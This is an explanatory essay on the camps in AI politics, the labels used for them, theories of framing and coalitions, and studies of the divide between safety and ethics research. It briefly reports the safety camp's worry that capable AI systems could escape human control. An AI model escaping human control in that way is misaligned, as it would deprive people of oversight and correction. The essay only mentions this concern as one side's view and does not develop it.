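# How AI Safety Factions Are Grouped and Divided, and What This Does to Policy

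## The camps in the AI debate and their names

People who argue about how fast companies should build artificial intelligence (AI) and how closely governments should control it fall into several loose camps. Some fear that very capable systems will escape human control. Others want to stop harm that AI already does, for instance through biased software or mass surveillance. Still others think regulation is the greater danger. Journalists, lobbyists and the camps themselves use the names AI safety, AI ethics, effective altruist, longtermist, accelerationist, populist and "doomer". Members chose some of these names, and opponents and observers supplied the rest. One person can have several.

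In September 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported an effort by allies of President Trump to make Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, the face of AI "doomerism". Days later, a profile, *AI's man of the moment* (Berkowitz, 2026), placed him at a private White House dinner with Trump. *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reported that Moreno, a Republican senator, then accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" to AI ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026) made the opposite complaint, that the company talks piously about averting an AI apocalypse while the listing and the breakneck pace of the technology bring one closer.

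So Amodei either exaggerates the danger or adds to it. People who share his fears disagree about him too. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for new AI journalists, describes one group that regards Anthropic as a hypocrite for building what it warns about, and another that regards it as the cautious company that has to be at the frontier if anyone is to make AI safe. (Justen works at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Its funder, Coefficient Giving, is a major player in the second group.)

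### What each camp wants, and who named it

The AI safety camp is the research and advocacy community most concerned with loss of control, catastrophic misuse and human extinction. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a field guide to AI politics from the Higher Ground Institute, its mainstream wants binding rules now for the companies that build the most capable models. Its hardliners go much further. In 2023, one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has worked on AI safety since around 2000, called for a worldwide shutdown of AI development.

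The camp calls itself "AI safety", but the phrase used to cover practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's April 2023 guide, *Doomsday to Utopia*. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) explains that limiting "safety" to extinction annoys people outside the camp because it implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety matter for the people it misidentifies. By 2026 the word had at least four meanings in American politics, which Gage lists as extinction risk, bias and discrimination, child safety and, among investors who oppose regulation, disguised regulatory capture. "Doomer" is mostly a hostile name for anyone who warns of extinction.

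Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It began with donations to people in extreme poverty, which is still one of its main causes. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, drew many members towards AI, since extinction would wipe out that future. The shift took time, and in 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), sharply criticized Yudkowsky's institute. Open Philanthropy made advanced AI an official focus in 2016, and Justen estimates that it has spent more than $530 million on the cause since then. EA has no separate legislative programme for AI and influences government through the safety groups its donors support. Adherents coined the names "effective altruism" and "longtermism", though opponents of regulation now use "EA" as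 an accusation.

The AI ethics camp is most concerned with present harms in areas such as bias, accountability, labour and surveillance. It wants governments to hold developers responsible for what their systems do, and its influence shows in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022. The camp is named after the academic field, but Bristow and colleagues find the name misleading because longtermism and effective altruism are also positions in moral philosophy. Another common name for the camp's concerns, "near term", can sound like an accusation of short-sightedness, and it is inaccurate because discrimination will be around for a long time. Justen uses a less respectful label, "Bluesky AI", after the social network, for the wider left-leaning coalition that the ethics camp has merged into.

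Accelerationists want AI development sped up and lightly regulated. In late 2022, one group named itself "effective accelerationism" (e/acc), a play on effective altruism. Accelerationists fear delay (cures that come too late), government control of thought, and rules that protect large companies from small ones. The camp does not include the whole AI industry. Axios' *Silicon Valley's contemporary divides* (2023) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for early guardrails when the investor Marc Andreessen attacked talk of AI safety in June 2023. Fewer people now use the e/acc name, but much of its outlook is now shared by what Justen and Gage both call the tech right, the investors, founders and officials who back both the Trump administration and fast AI development. Their main request is a single federal law that would preempt (override) state AI laws.

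Populists on the right distrust the companies that the tech right champions. Figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley fear lost jobs, harm to children and families, and rule by a small technological elite. Their proposals include limits on minors' access to chatbots and on data centre construction, though The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes the proposals as sometimes vague, especially on labour. The magazine calls this group "the Skeptics", while Gage calls them "MAGA Populists". Neither wing represents the whole party, according to the magazine, because most elected Republicans belong to a large and persuadable middle that is generically pro-business and usually sides with the technologists.

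Populists on the left focus on who holds power over AI. Gage reports two demands, a moratorium on new data centres and a "token tax", which its supporters see as a way to force AI companies to negotiate. Senator Bernie Sanders is the best-known voice in this group, although Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* finds that few of his allies join him in warning about AI's dangers. "AI populist" is a label used by observers, who define it differently. Gage reserves it for a mostly progressive faction. The writer Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi interviewed in June 2026, applies it to people who see AI as the latest case of corporate elites concentrating power, which would also include many of Bannon's listeners.

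Child-safety and labour groups have plain descriptive names, but neither camp is united. Child-safety advocates agree that companies should be held responsible for harm to minors but disagree about the remedy. Fairplay, Encode and Design It For Us want a legal duty of care and checks on users' ages. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation regard age checks as an identity checkpoint for the whole internet. Among unions, the building trades want the construction jobs that data centres bring, two unions representing teachers and professors fund a campaign against AI-industry money, and the actors' and writers' unions are fighting over consent and pay for training data. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has not brought them to a common position, according to Gage.

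### Four ways to belong

These descriptions sort people by belief, but people in the debate also sort each other by funding, employer and social circle. The four criteria often put the same person in different camps.

Some prominent people are hard to place in one camp. Justen reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, once organised a reading group for LessWrong, the web forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. He is now a leading donor to the tech right's election network, which puts him among the opponents of AI safety despite his old social circle. Working at OpenAI doesn't identify a person's camp either, since in September 2026 the largest single donor to the Guardrails Alliance, a group that wants to make AI-industry money politically toxic, was an OpenAI employee. Elon Musk is also hard to place. He gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a safety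 non-profit, as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) recounts, and in 2023 he signed its open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. By 2026 his company SpaceX was selling shares partly on the promise of superhuman AI. Even Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that the interim meaning of life was to reach the "Singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, as fast as possible.

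Social ties matter to some extent. An ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises, found a close-knit safety community with roots in EA and longtermism, its own jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Anthropic has personal as well as intellectual links to that community. Karnofsky married Amodei's sister Daniela, an Anthropic co-founder, and later joined the company; Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, was an early investor. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, came to AI safety from outside that circle because the arguments persuaded them, so their views can't be inferred from EA funding.

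Bristow and colleagues find that the ethics and safety camps also share some beliefs. Both back many of the same policies and distrust companies that regulate themselves. The deepest disagreement they identify is over how likely uncontrollable AI agents are. Safety researchers generally expect such agents to become possible, while ethics researchers consider the prospect negligible for the foreseeable future. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) adds that the two fields start from different problems, control for safety and justice for ethics.

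### Lumping and splitting

Because the boundaries are this loose, speakers can move them. *Lumping* means treating several camps as one, either to attack or to unite them. *Splitting* means insisting that camps others group together are distinct, or setting them against each other. Critics and advocates both lump and split, so there are four uses in all.

Critics group different camps together to discredit them. Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", as quoted in Prospect magazine, lists "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" together as misguided concerns, treating two camps that have long quarrelled as one enemy. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, does something similar from the opposite side, presenting Silicon Valley's expectation of superhuman AI as one body of cult-like belief. Critics use the acronym TESCREAL in the same way, to group seven movements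 ranging from transhumanism to longtermism.

Advocates group the camps together to unite them. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, in a paper summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), asked researchers on near-term and long-term problems to use an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people agree on a practical step without reconciling their reasons for it. In the post *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) goes further, urging the safety movement to enlist partisan groups on the left and the right at once. The premise is that politicians improve their standing by taking up a popular cause, without harming the cause. The evidence is a handful of anecdotes, including one about conservatives who dislike Sanders but applauded him for opposing a brand of surveillance camera.

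Critics who split a camp aim to divide or isolate their opponents. Humans First, a group with roots in the Tea Party movement, protests against data centres and says it speaks for Trump's base. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that people familiar with the administration said nobody in the group has any influence in the White House. Other critics called it a front aligned with the left. Whatever the truth about the group's membership, these claims separate the complaint about data centres from Trump's own voters.

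Advocates draw distinctions between camps to distance themselves from other groups. Many ethics researchers publicly criticised the 2023 pause letter, although they too wanted restraints on the industry. Anthropic plays down its connections to effective altruism.

A speaker's purpose in grouping or separating the camps does not show whether the description is accurate. Justen thinks Anthropic's connections to EA are clear. If so, the company understates a real tie when it separates itself from EA. Andreessen hides a real disagreement by grouping different camps together. Stix and Maas group researchers together to encourage cooperation, but they also make a sound argument for finer distinctions, since researchers' disagreements do not divide neatly into near-term and long-term camps.

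### How the list of factions changed

The safety camp goes back to the Extropians, an internet mailing list, around 1995. Conferences in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and Asilomar, California, in January 2017 brought concern about safe AI to more researchers. The Centre for Human-Compatible AI, a safety group, opened in August 2016, and the AI Now Institute, an ethics group, opened in November 2017. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) still listed both under "Ethics and safety". Two annual ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, began in 2018, according to *AI Safety* (2024). By August 2022 the division was familiar enough for Piper (2022) to explain it to general readers in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*. ChatGPT and e/acc arrived later that year, and the pause letter came in March 2023. In July 2025, populists from both parties helped defeat a federal moratorium on state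 AI laws.

Three maps of the camps show how this changed the list. Semafor published one within days of the pause letter. Schneier and Sanders published another in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (September 2023). Gage updated hers just after the November 2026 midterm elections.

| Concern or interest | Semafor, March 2023 | Schneier and Sanders, September 2023 | Gage, November 2026 |
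|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, extinction | "Killer robots" | Doomsayers | AI Safety |
| Bias and discrimination | Bias | Reformers | AI Ethics |
| Lost jobs | Job loss | No faction | AI Populists |
| China, defence, terrorism | National security | Warriors | No faction |
| Fast growth, light rules | Mentioned, not on the list | Partly among the Warriors | Tech Right |
| Conservative distrust of Big Tech | Absent | Absent | MAGA Populists |
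| Drafting workable bills | Absent | Absent | Pragmatists |

Despite its title, Semafor's list is a list of worries (privacy is the fifth), and one person could hold all of them. The only group it identifies is effective altruism, a rich "subculture" that one of the two writers ties to the most extreme warnings. Schneier and Sanders sort people by the words they use. Doomsayers talk about safety, reformers about ethics or integrity, and warriors about security and competition. Schneier and Sanders openly side with the reformers, and their names for the other two groups are hardly neutral. Their method also misplaces people. They class Sam Altman of OpenAI as a warrior, but months earlier he had signed a public statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

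Gage's factions have donors, candidates and voting records, and political party matters for the first time. National security is no longer on the list, probably because everyone now claims it as their cause. Justen observes that people use "beat China" to argue for and against regulation, and for and against limits on chip exports. Child-safety and labour groups are among the most active lobbies on AI, but none of the three maps gives them their own category. Gage treats them as coalitions with internal disagreements.

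Even six factions are too many for most election coverage. The campaign-finance tracker that Gage uses for her figures has only two categories of political committee, "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". The "pro-safety" category includes both the network that Anthropic funds and the Guardrails Alliance, whose stated goal, if achieved, would make Anthropic's money politically toxic too.

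## How grouping people under a label can change policy

A donor who looks at a tracker with two categories sees two sides, and may give or withhold money on that basis. A legislator may decide a vote the same way. Theories of how this could happen come from research on cold war news, Victorian physics lectures, a natural history museum, fishing rules and the American civil rights movement. They describe the AI case fairly well, but are much weaker as proof that a particular label changed a particular law.

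### Labels and frames

In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines framing an issue as picking out some parts of it and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. A speaker can use framing to define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. In Entman's example, American journalists during the cold war presented foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and favoured American support for the other side.

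The main frame at the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023 was existential risk, meaning threats to the survival of humanity. The problem is extinction, the causes are malicious users and machines that escape control, the judgement is that no harm could be graver, and the remedy is technical oversight of the most capable models. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, responded with a question quoted in *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024): when an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs, is that not "existential for her"? Harris kept the word "existential" but applied it to a different problem, with a different cause and victim. She offered no remedy in that sentence, but Entman notes that a frame need not include all four parts.

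Entman, drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, argues that a frame is most powerful once a common term conveys it, as "affirmative action" does, because a speaker who then chooses a different term may lose credibility or confuse the audience. "Doomer" is a term of this kind. Anyone who accepts the word has partly accepted that the problem is alarm, that its cause is the temperament of the people raising it, and that the sensible response is to ignore them. "AI safety" can have a similar effect when it refers only to extinction.

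Entman's best-known evidence that wording affects choices comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described one option as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same option as letting 400 people die, 22 percent chose it. Wording may affect legislators voting on AI less, because the participants had no party or donors to answer to and no earlier opinion about the disease. Legislators usually have a party and donors, and often already have an opinion about AI. Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own beliefs to it.

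Organisers also use frames to find allies. *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) identifies four ways of doing this, based on fieldwork in religious, peace and neighbourhood movements. Two of them matter most for alliances between camps. A later review, *Framing and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000), defines the first, *frame bridging*, as linking frames that are ideologically compatible but organisationally unconnected. West German activists did this in the late 1980s by bringing peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups into a campaign against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. In the second, *frame extension*, which is riskier, organisers add a concern outside their primary interests because they expect it to matter to potential recruits.

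The AI ethics and AI safety camps both distrust companies that regulate themselves, so a campaign for outside testing could bridge them without requiring either to change its views. Senator Sanders extends a frame when he adds warnings about AI's dangers to a case about corporate power, and few of his allies have followed him. Benford and Snow report similar trouble in other movements, where extending a frame has set off internal quarrels over ideological purity, efficiency and turf. They also cite a hypothesis from the study of the German campaigns that a frame covering more problems can reach more groups, but only if people can plausibly connect the problems. Biased hiring software and human extinction are hard to connect as harms, but easier to connect as possible results of companies releasing systems that nobody outside has checked.

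### Boundary work

Scientists have long had to persuade the public that their work deserves authority and money that other people's work does not. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) uses the term "boundary work" to mean attributing selected qualities to science in order to set it apart from something else. Its main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who gave public lectures at the Royal Institution in Victorian London. Tyndall changed his description of science to suit the rival he was facing. He presented it as empirical and useful when the rival was the Church, and as abstract and pure when the rivals were engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs had convinced many Britons that progress did not need scientists. Both descriptions had some truth in them.

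Gieryn expects boundary work on three kinds of occasion, and all of them have counterparts in AI.

In *expansion*, members of a profession claim authority over a subject that already has its own experts. The 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, can be read this way. By placing extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, its signatories claimed a say for AI researchers on global catastrophe, which other experts already studied.

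Another is *expulsion*, when insiders turn a rival into an outsider with words such as "pseudo" or "amateur". Anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh did this to phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), Bryson, a critic from the ethics side, called the Center for AI Safety's statement "openly regulatory interference". This charge similarly recasts the signatories as lobbyists rather than scientists giving advice.

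The remaining occasion is *protection of autonomy*, when a profession wants to avoid outside control. In 1982, officials in the Reagan administration wanted tighter limits on unclassified research that might help the Soviet military. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences replied that university research was basic science and that the Soviets were getting their technology elsewhere, for instance through espionage. It also reminded legislators that American technology depended on basic science. AI developers draw a similar line when they argue that the law should apply to people who misuse a model and not to the people who make it.

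Gieryn does not accuse any of these people of bad faith, because science really is both pure and applied. The Edinburgh anatomists protected their own positions by excluding phrenology, and they were also right to reject its claims about skulls.

*Towards a Socioeconomics of Hype* (2026) examines boundary work among people who build and finance AI, using interviews with 37 entrepreneurs, engineers, technologists and investors in New York. The interviewees distinguished their own work from that of the "hype-beasts" of San Francisco, although they drew on the same expectations about AI's transformative potential and also profited from them. The distinction therefore did not reflect different beliefs about what AI will do. It made the New York scene look legitimate and gave a moral justification for investing there. The interviews are good evidence of how people talk but only indirect evidence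 of where money goes, because they cannot show that an investor would have invested elsewhere without the distinction.

### One word, several meanings

People can also cooperate without agreeing on what they are doing, and a vague word may help them. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, which Annie Alexander, a wealthy amateur naturalist, founded in 1908. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to study evolution and needed the help of amateur collectors, hired field hands, private patrons and university administrators, who each had different reasons for taking part.

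Star and Griesemer attribute the museum's success to two things. Grinnell wrote precise rules for collecting and recording specimens, which everyone could follow whatever their motives. The participants also shared what Star and Griesemer call *boundary objects*, such as the animals and terrain of California. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing. It can be an abstract concept as well as a physical object such as a stuffed bird.

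Wang argues that AI safety is a boundary object, and uses two American documents to show how much its meaning can vary. In SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, safety meant mainly that an AI model would not cause mass casualties or great financial damage. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, it meant that a system had passed independent audits, used data narrowly and did not discriminate. Software that rejects qualified job applicants because of their race, but could not help anyone build a weapon, could therefore be safe under SB 1047 and fail the Blueprint. Conversely, a model that meets the Blueprint's standard could still cause a catastrophe.

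Wang thinks the loose meaning of "AI safety" lets different communities work together and keeps what safety means open to public argument. But he also describes a case where it hides a choice. When American officials treat competition with China as part of AI safety, export controls on chips become a safety measure, and people can easily forget that rising tension between the two countries could itself make a catastrophe more likely.

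The Berkeley museum had Grinnell's rulebook as well as its shared specimens, but people who use the phrase "AI safety" have no common rulebook. This does little harm in a speech, where each listener can supply a meaning. But a law that creates duties for developers needs a definition, and when someone drafts one, allies who agreed on the phrase may discover that they wanted different things.

### Coalitions and their radicals

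A shared label does not show that people are working together. In a chapter of *Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier, 2007), the political scientist Paul Sabatier and his co-author Christopher Weible require members of an *advocacy coalition* to share certain beliefs and also to coordinate their actions to a non-trivial degree. Legislators, officials, researchers and campaigners can all belong to the same coalition.

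The beliefs come in three tiers. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as the relative importance of liberty and equality. Policy core beliefs apply those values to a whole field, and include whose welfare counts and how serious the problem is. Secondary beliefs concern details such as particular rules and budgets, and people change these most readily. Around Lake Tahoe, supporters of land development and supporters of preservation might agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe.

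By this test, AI ethics and AI safety look like two coalitions that can agree on particular rules, though their dispute about uncontrollable AI agents concerns policy core beliefs. "Doomers" fit the test less well. The word covers both Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide shutdown, and people who want companies to test their models before release, and sharing a label doesn't make them coordinate.

Sabatier and Weible also describe the "devil shift", the tendency to see opponents as more powerful, more evil and less trustworthy than they probably are. They say it happens because people feel defeats more than victories and filter new information through what they already believe. As a result, ties within a coalition grow closer and contact with the other side declines. A broad label probably makes this worse, because it lets people blame everyone on the other side for whatever its most extreme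 member has said.

Radicals' actions can also help or harm the reputation and effectiveness of more moderate groups on their own side. Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, uses that term for this influence. Whether a group counts as radical depends on how legitimate outside audiences consider its aims, language and tactics. Haines first tested the idea on the civil rights movement, where he found that moderate Black organisations received more outside money as militant ones became prominent. Morgan (1990) explains in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* that this test relied on income from outside sources such as churches, labour unions, foundations and the government. Income is only one sign of a group's effectiveness, and much else changed in those years.

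*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one on animal rights and one on climate. In both, the presence of a radical faction raised support for a moderate faction of the same movement. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) describe how this can work in politics, citing research on the women's movement in Texas, where moderates gained a hearing with political elites by publicly distancing themselves from radicals.

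AI safety activists disagree about whether radicals will help moderates. A volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, replied to a forum post by Buck and described a "pincer movement" in which radicals prepare an audience for moderates. Radical activism also carries risks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown over an alleged threat by an activist, reportedly a senior member of the protest group Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

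The Texas mechanism depends on an audience that can tell radicals from moderates. If opponents persuade legislators that everyone worried about extinction is a doomer, moderates can no longer benefit from the contrast, and they share the blame for whatever the radicals do. Moderates therefore have a practical reason to split from radicals, even when doing so annoys people who agree with them about the danger.

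### From a label to a vote

These theories can be joined into a causal chain. A label affects who will work with whom, the resulting alliance affects who will fund it, allies and funders influence the text of a bill, and legislators vote on that text. The chain is plausible, but researchers have tested little of it, even for older movements. Benford (1997), who co-wrote the original work on frame alignment, complained that the field still needed systematic empirical studies. Olzak and Ryo, in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, remark that sociologists often assert, but rarely test, the claim that having many kinds of organisation helps a movement succeed.

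Evidence that a label has affected an alliance would be a change in cooperation without a change in position. If two groups sign joint letters for years, and one stops signing after a hostile label becomes attached to the other but still asks for the same rules, that would suggest the label caused the split. If their positions had also moved apart, the label might only have given a name to a real disagreement. In his research on marine reserves in California, Weible asked participants which organisations they sought to coordinate with. A researcher could measure changes in cooperation by asking AI groups the same question before and after a label spreads.

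Funding leaves better records, but funders can influence how a movement frames its cause as well as respond to that framing. *The Price of Civil Rights* attributes the shift by the NAACP, the leading American civil rights organisation, from campaigning against racial violence to campaigning against segregated education after 1930 largely to its biggest funder, the Garland Fund. Benford and Snow cite a similar finding, that the civil rights movement settled on a language of rights because of who controlled funding and which groups political elites favoured or repressed. To show that a label changed funding in AI, a researcher would need grants that changed after the label spread, and preferably a comparison with similar groups that weren't given the label or a funder's own account of the decision.

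Successive drafts of a bill can show an effect on its text. The evidence is strong if a clause on discrimination disappears soon after safety groups complain that it makes their bill look partisan, and the sponsor's letters or testimony give that reason. Without such letters or testimony, the clause might have been removed because a company lobbied against it or a lawyer thought it would not survive in court.

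The effect of a label is hardest to show in votes. A legislator who calls a bill "doomer" legislation in a speech may have decided to oppose it months earlier to please a donor or the party. Better evidence would be a legislator who changed sides after the label spread, while the bill's text, the party's position and the money stayed the same. Researchers could also describe one bill to different legislative staff under different labels, much as Kahneman and Tversky varied the wording of their disease problem, although what staff recommend in an experiment may not match how legislators vote.

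Sabatier and Weible offer a broader rival explanation, which is that major policy change usually follows a shock, such as a disaster or a change of government, or a negotiated agreement between coalitions. Coalitions also need more than a good name, and Sabatier and Weible list legal authority, public opinion, information, active supporters, money and skilful leaders among their resources. In AI, the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 raised public attention and brought many of the labels into wider use at about the same time, so the effects of the attention and the labels are difficult to separate.

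### An invented vote

This invented example shows why the same label can ruin one proposal and hardly affect another. A legislature has 100 members, and a bill needs 51 votes. Some members want rules to prevent catastrophes (safety rules), and some want rules against discrimination (fairness rules). The 15 who want only fairness rules will vote for a bill that contains both. The outcome of a joint bill depends on whether the 25 who want only safety rules will accept fairness rules too.

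| What members want | Members | Safety bill | Joint bill, if the 25 reject fairness rules | Joint bill, if the 25 tolerate them | Ban on all such rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of rule | 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety rules only | 25 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fairness rules only | 15 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neither | 30 | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Votes in favour** | **100** | **55** | **45** | **70** | **30** |

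Suppose a safety bill has the support of 55 members of a 100-member legislature and needs 51 votes to pass. If its opponents call it a "doomer bill" and five supporters become afraid to vote for it, the bill fails with 50 votes, even though its text and the other 95 members' positions haven't changed.

Whether the sponsors should have written a joint bill depends on how many of the 25 would tolerate fairness rules. If none would, the bill fails with 45 votes. It needs at least six of them to pass, and with more than ten it has more support than the safety bill had. With all 25 it gets 70 votes, and losing the same five frightened members would still leave it with 65.

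Members who oppose both safety and fairness rules can also defeat a bill by helping to combine the two. Suppose the safety bill reaches the floor and someone proposes an amendment that adds fairness rules. The 45 members who want fairness rules vote for it. The 30 who want no rules at all also vote for it, because they know the other 25 will reject the amended bill. The amendment passes with 75 votes, but the amended bill then fails with 45.

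A ban on all such rules is much less likely to pass. The 30 members who want neither support it, and the other 70 vote against it. Even if the five frightened members switched to supporting the ban, it would have 35 votes and need 16 more.

Those 70 members are a *blocking coalition*, an alliance that agrees only on what to stop. An *enacting coalition* has to agree on the text of a law and have the votes to pass it. Sabatier and Weible describe a real blocking coalition in their research on marine reserves. Commercial and recreational fishers in California united against the reserves while disagreeing about what had caused the problem. Similarly, the populists who helped defeat the federal moratorium in July 2025 did not have to agree on which AI laws the states should pass.

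The difference is larger in the American system than in a single chamber of 100. Sabatier and Weible point out that a major reform in the United States has to get through several veto points and in practice needs a supermajority. Its supporters must hold together at every stage, because opponents can defeat it by stopping it at any one of them.

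## How deep the divide between AI safety and AI ethics research is

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly publish separately, and a coalition holds together more easily if its members already know each other. Several recent studies measure the divide, but some of their most striking numbers depend on how they sorted people into camps.

### Who writes with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched one of 114 safety keywords (such as "reward hacking") or 102 ethics keywords (such as "predictive policing"). Many of the matches were irrelevant, so they used a language model to discard papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

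Each paper's score was the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. A paper with only safety matches was "pure" safety, one with only ethics matches was "pure" ethics, and the rest were "mixed". Authors were labeled in the same way, based on their papers. The main result is that 83.1 percent of co-authorship links joined two people in the same camp. If people in two camps of similar size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50 percent.

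The network covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, of whom 27 percent were pure safety, 22 percent pure ethics and 51 percent mixed, which makes the 83.1 percent puzzling. By Roytburg and Miller's definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because the paper would have to match only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. Every link across the divide must therefore involve a mixed author, so Roytburg and Miller cannot be right to describe the 83.1 percent as collaboration between people who work exclusively on one side.

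According to the other published figures, safety authors had 73.5 percent of their links within their camp and ethics authors had 68.2 percent. For every 100 links across the divide, there were therefore about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, which puts 491 of 591 links, or 83.1 percent, within a camp. The figures fit together only if everyone counted belongs to exactly one of two camps, so the calculation must have assigned mixed authors to one camp or the other, presumably the one they leaned towards.

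The labels come from the same papers as the co-authorship links, so two people who usually write together will have similar keywords and tend to be placed in the same camp, whatever they think of the other camp. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions in which they had randomly shuffled the labels, but shuffling also removes this built-in similarity, so the comparison cannot correct for it. A fairer test would label authors using one set of papers and count their co-authorships in another.

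The 51 percent figure is no more reliable, because the safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "transparency". An author can therefore be classed as mixed without doing any work the other camp would recognise as its own.

The abstract also reports that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the camps, but the underlying result is about authors. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and 88.1 percent of these chains ran through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was 86.4 percent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people who connect the whole network, rather than from the divide between the camps.

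The results on distance are also mixed. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent when the network's labels are randomized. But only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics authors are that close, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five links of a random safety researcher than of a random colleague in ethics. Specialists probably cluster, since the difference from chance is statistically significant, but 83 percent is not a reliable measure of how much.

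### Mostly silence

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied how papers deal with the tension between AI safety and AI ethics. They drew 3,555 papers from the two main ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, and from a safety collection they compiled from an earlier review and the output of laboratories, institutes and individual researchers.

They distinguish four modes of engagement. *Radical confrontation* means using a paper to try to discredit the other side. *Disengagement* means refusing to discuss the other side's ideas in substance. In *compartmentalized coexistence*, each field acknowledges the other but keeps to its own agenda, as when a conference has separate safety and fairness panels that never meet. *Critical bridging* means setting out the disagreements while looking for work both fields can do together.

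GPT-6 Luna, a language model, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly the paper addresses the tensions between the fields, and integration is how far it brings their concerns together constructively. The two scores determine the paper's mode.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,392 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
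| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

To check the model, a person independently scored 272 papers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration. That is good enough to support the overall pattern, but the counts for small groups are unreliable. If the model missed confrontation in 1 percent of the papers it classed as disengaged, the true number of confronting papers would be about double the model's count.

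"Disengagement" is also too strong a word for most of the 95.4 percent, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as deliberate refusal, and we can't infer a motive from a low score. There is no particular reason for a paper about detecting outliers in data to mention a quarrel with ethics researchers. The scores do show that silence is normal in the research literature and that open hostility is rare, at under 1 percent of papers.

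Of the 32 confronting papers, 26 are from the ethics side. This is weak evidence that ethics researchers are the more hostile group, because the safety collection excludes blog posts, and safety researchers do much of their arguing on forums such as LessWrong. The quarrel is also much more prominent in open letters and on social media than in conference proceedings. Bristow and colleagues think both traditional and social media overstate the quarrel.

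About 44 percent of confrontational papers and the same share of bridging papers discuss how to anticipate catastrophe and whether people are describing it in the right way, compared with 21 percent of coexisting papers. Researchers who confront the other field may therefore know its arguments better than those who coexist with it.

### Shared and separate problems

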